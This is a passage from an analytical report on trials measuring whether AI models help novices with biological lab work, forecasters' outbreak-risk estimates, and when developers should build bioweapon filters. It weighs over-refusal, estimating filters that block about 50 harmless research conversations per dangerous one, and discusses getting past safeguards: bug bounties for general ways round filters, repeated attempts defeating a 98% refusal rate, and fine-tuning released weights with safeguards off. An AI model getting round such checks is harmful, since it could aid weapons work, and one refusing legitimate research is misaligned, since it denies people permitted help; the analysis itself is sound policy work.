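The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from models. They seem to have greatly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them were noisy.

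The researchers also asked how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

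That fall can't be attributed to the trial alone, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts. It is also small compared with the original disagreement. At first, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey.

Parry and colleagues then asked how the results of a future trial would change estimates of the risk. If a repeat trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

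These answers fit together surprisingly well. Suppose a share s of the 0.3% risk grows in proportion to novices' success, while the rest stays the same. A fivefold rise in success then gives

0.3% × (1 + 4s) = 0.7%

so s is about a third. With the same share, a tenfold rise to 50% success would give 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that forecasters chose. As a group, they answered as if novices' laboratory skill mattered for about a third of the risk, and the other two-thirds came from accidents, trained people or obstacles outside the laboratory.

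This interpretation is based on group medians, and perhaps few individual forecasters thought this way. The question also wasn't purely about cause and effect. If a chatbot could get a quarter of novices through the core tasks, models would probably help experts more too, and the forecasters may have included that in their estimates.

The absolute change is more useful for a decision than the doubling. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% is 0.4 percentage points a year. If each outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, that would mean an average of 400 additional deaths a year, and a severe pandemic would kill far more. If each did $1 trillion of damage, the added expected cost would be $4 billion a year. Losses of this size would justify expensive precautions.

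The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. They mostly agreed about 2026, with the middle half of forecasts running from 6% to 7.5%, but the result of a single trial could easily fall outside that range. Even if the true rate were 7%, chance alone would often produce results of 4% or 10% in a group the size of Active Site's.

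### What different results would support

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| No gain, narrow interval | Release with ordinary safeguards, or relaxing strict ones, for the kinds of user and task tested | Conclusions about experts, other tasks or better tools |
| No gain, wide interval | Keeping current safeguards and running a larger trial or one with an easier main task | Relaxing safeguards, or claiming that the model is safe |
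| Gains only in early steps | Getting safeguards ready and testing again soon, with more time and training | Claiming that novices can already finish |
| Large gain from start to finish | Switching on strong safeguards, withholding weights and considering rules for all comparable models | A precise estimate of how many attacks would succeed |
| Gains only for experts | Limiting the most sensitive help to verified users, and closer study of CB-2 | Blocking basic questions from students |

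Whether a trial's interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. Luca Righetti of METR gives 15 points as an example of an effect large enough to matter for policy. The Active Site trial ruled out a gain of that size, since the upper end of its interval was 6.9 points. If a government considered a gain of 5 points unacceptable, the same trial would be inconclusive.

A developer could turn this into a rule before a trial begins, such as relaxing safeguards only if the whole interval lies below 5 points and tightening them if the best estimate is above 5 points, even if the interval includes zero. Under this rule, Active Site's result would have changed nothing, because the interval reached 6.9 and the best estimate was slightly below zero. The rule deliberately makes it easier to tighten safeguards than to relax them, because a pandemic can't be reversed the way an unnecessary filter can.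 It would sometimes tighten safeguards because of a chance result, which is a reason to run a larger trial afterwards.

Gains in early steps are the hardest pattern to interpret. Active Site's results showed this pattern, as the model arm had a larger lead at most stages than at the finish. Hong and colleagues think people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. But those people may equally be about to reach a step that no chatbot can help them complete. Extending the trial for everyone still working on a task would help to distinguish these possibilities, and would cost less than starting again.

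A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs stronger evidence of safety than the first row describes. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on biology and connect it to better tools years after the trial, so a null result with an ordinary chatbot is weak evidence about what the same weights could eventually do. The developer would need a trial designed to measure that later help, with the safeguards off, and should judge the result by the upper end of the interval around the estimated effect.

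Public rules apply to many models and are slow to change. A law that used one multiple of the internet-only success rate as its trigger would become out of date as that rate changed, and it could rank results wrongly, as the calculation of additional attacks showed. Lawmakers could instead require developers to report success rates in both arms, with intervals, and let a regulator set and revise the trigger. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that policy has to follow repeated testing with people rather than a one-off judgment about current models. Righetti adds that trials should be only one part of the evidence, because they could understate what people will achieve with more practice and better tools.

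### Building safeguards before a trial demands them

Righetti distinguishes between when a company should start building safeguards and when it must have them working reliably. Filters for weapons-related content probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a company waits until a trial shows danger before building safeguards, it will have to either release the model without tested safeguards or delay the release. Under his proposal for trials every six months, the wait for safeguards would add to the time already passed since the previous trial.

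Anthropic followed this approach with Opus 4. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not tests showed a need. It said it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to learn from running them. The main new protection was a set of language models that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first these filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found general ways round the filters, and the scheme revealed a few weaknesses that it could fix.

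Zhang and colleagues make a related argument for publishing evidence of uplift. They accept that their results could draw attention to a dangerous use of AI, but think hiding them would prevent others from designing safeguards in time.

The best argument against filters is that they also block legitimate research by mistake. People with good reasons to ask about viruses vastly outnumber those who want a weapon. Suppose a company handles a million conversations about biology each month and 100 come from would-be attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly stops 0.5% of everyone else will block 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones from researchers, students and curious people. That is more than 50 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. If the filter wrongly stopped only 0.1%, the ratio would fall to about ten to one.

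Whether the filters are worthwhile depends heavily on what trials find. In the forecasters' hypothetical case, where a quarter of novices succeed with a model, the additional risk was at least 400 expected deaths a year if each outbreak killed 100,000 people. If filters prevented a quarter of those deaths, they would save 100 lives a year while wrongly blocking 60,000 conversations, or 600 for each life saved. Most people would accept that unless the blocked research was saving many lives. Given the actual 2025 result, where novices with models did no better than novices without them, the same filters would prevent much less harm, and 60,000 blocked conversations would be harder to defend.

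Righetti notes that wrongly refused scientific questions will matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. He sees this as another reason to introduce filters early, because companies can use testing and customer complaints to make them more accurate before they have to be strict. Anthropic reported that the released version of its filters raised far fewer false alarms than the research version, and that the filters added moderately to its computing costs. It didn't say how many legitimate users they affected.

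Early safeguards can also stay in place without much evidence that they are needed. Anthropic said it might switch off the protections for Opus 4 if it later found them unnecessary. By the time it released Opus 5, it was treating its models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it was deciding how strict its filters should be rather than whether to have them. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons. A trial with novices would be particularly useful for a model like that, because either result could plausibly change the safeguards Anthropic uses for it.

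Safeguards also need their own measurements. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. That figure measures how the model responds to a set of test questions, not how much a persistent person could achieve. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. A trial that gives one group the protected model and another the unprotected one would show how much of the uplift the safeguards remove.

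Building filters early seems right, since a company can keep them loose until the evidence calls for more. Using them at full strictness from the start is harder to justify for models that add little to what people can already do, even when the company can exempt people who need access. Anthropic lets vetted users bypass some filters if their organisation has passed its checks, has basic security and has a record of following its rules. It continues to monitor these users and can switch the filters back on. The exemption spares large laboratories most of the false alarms, but a student or independent researcher without such an organisation would still face them.
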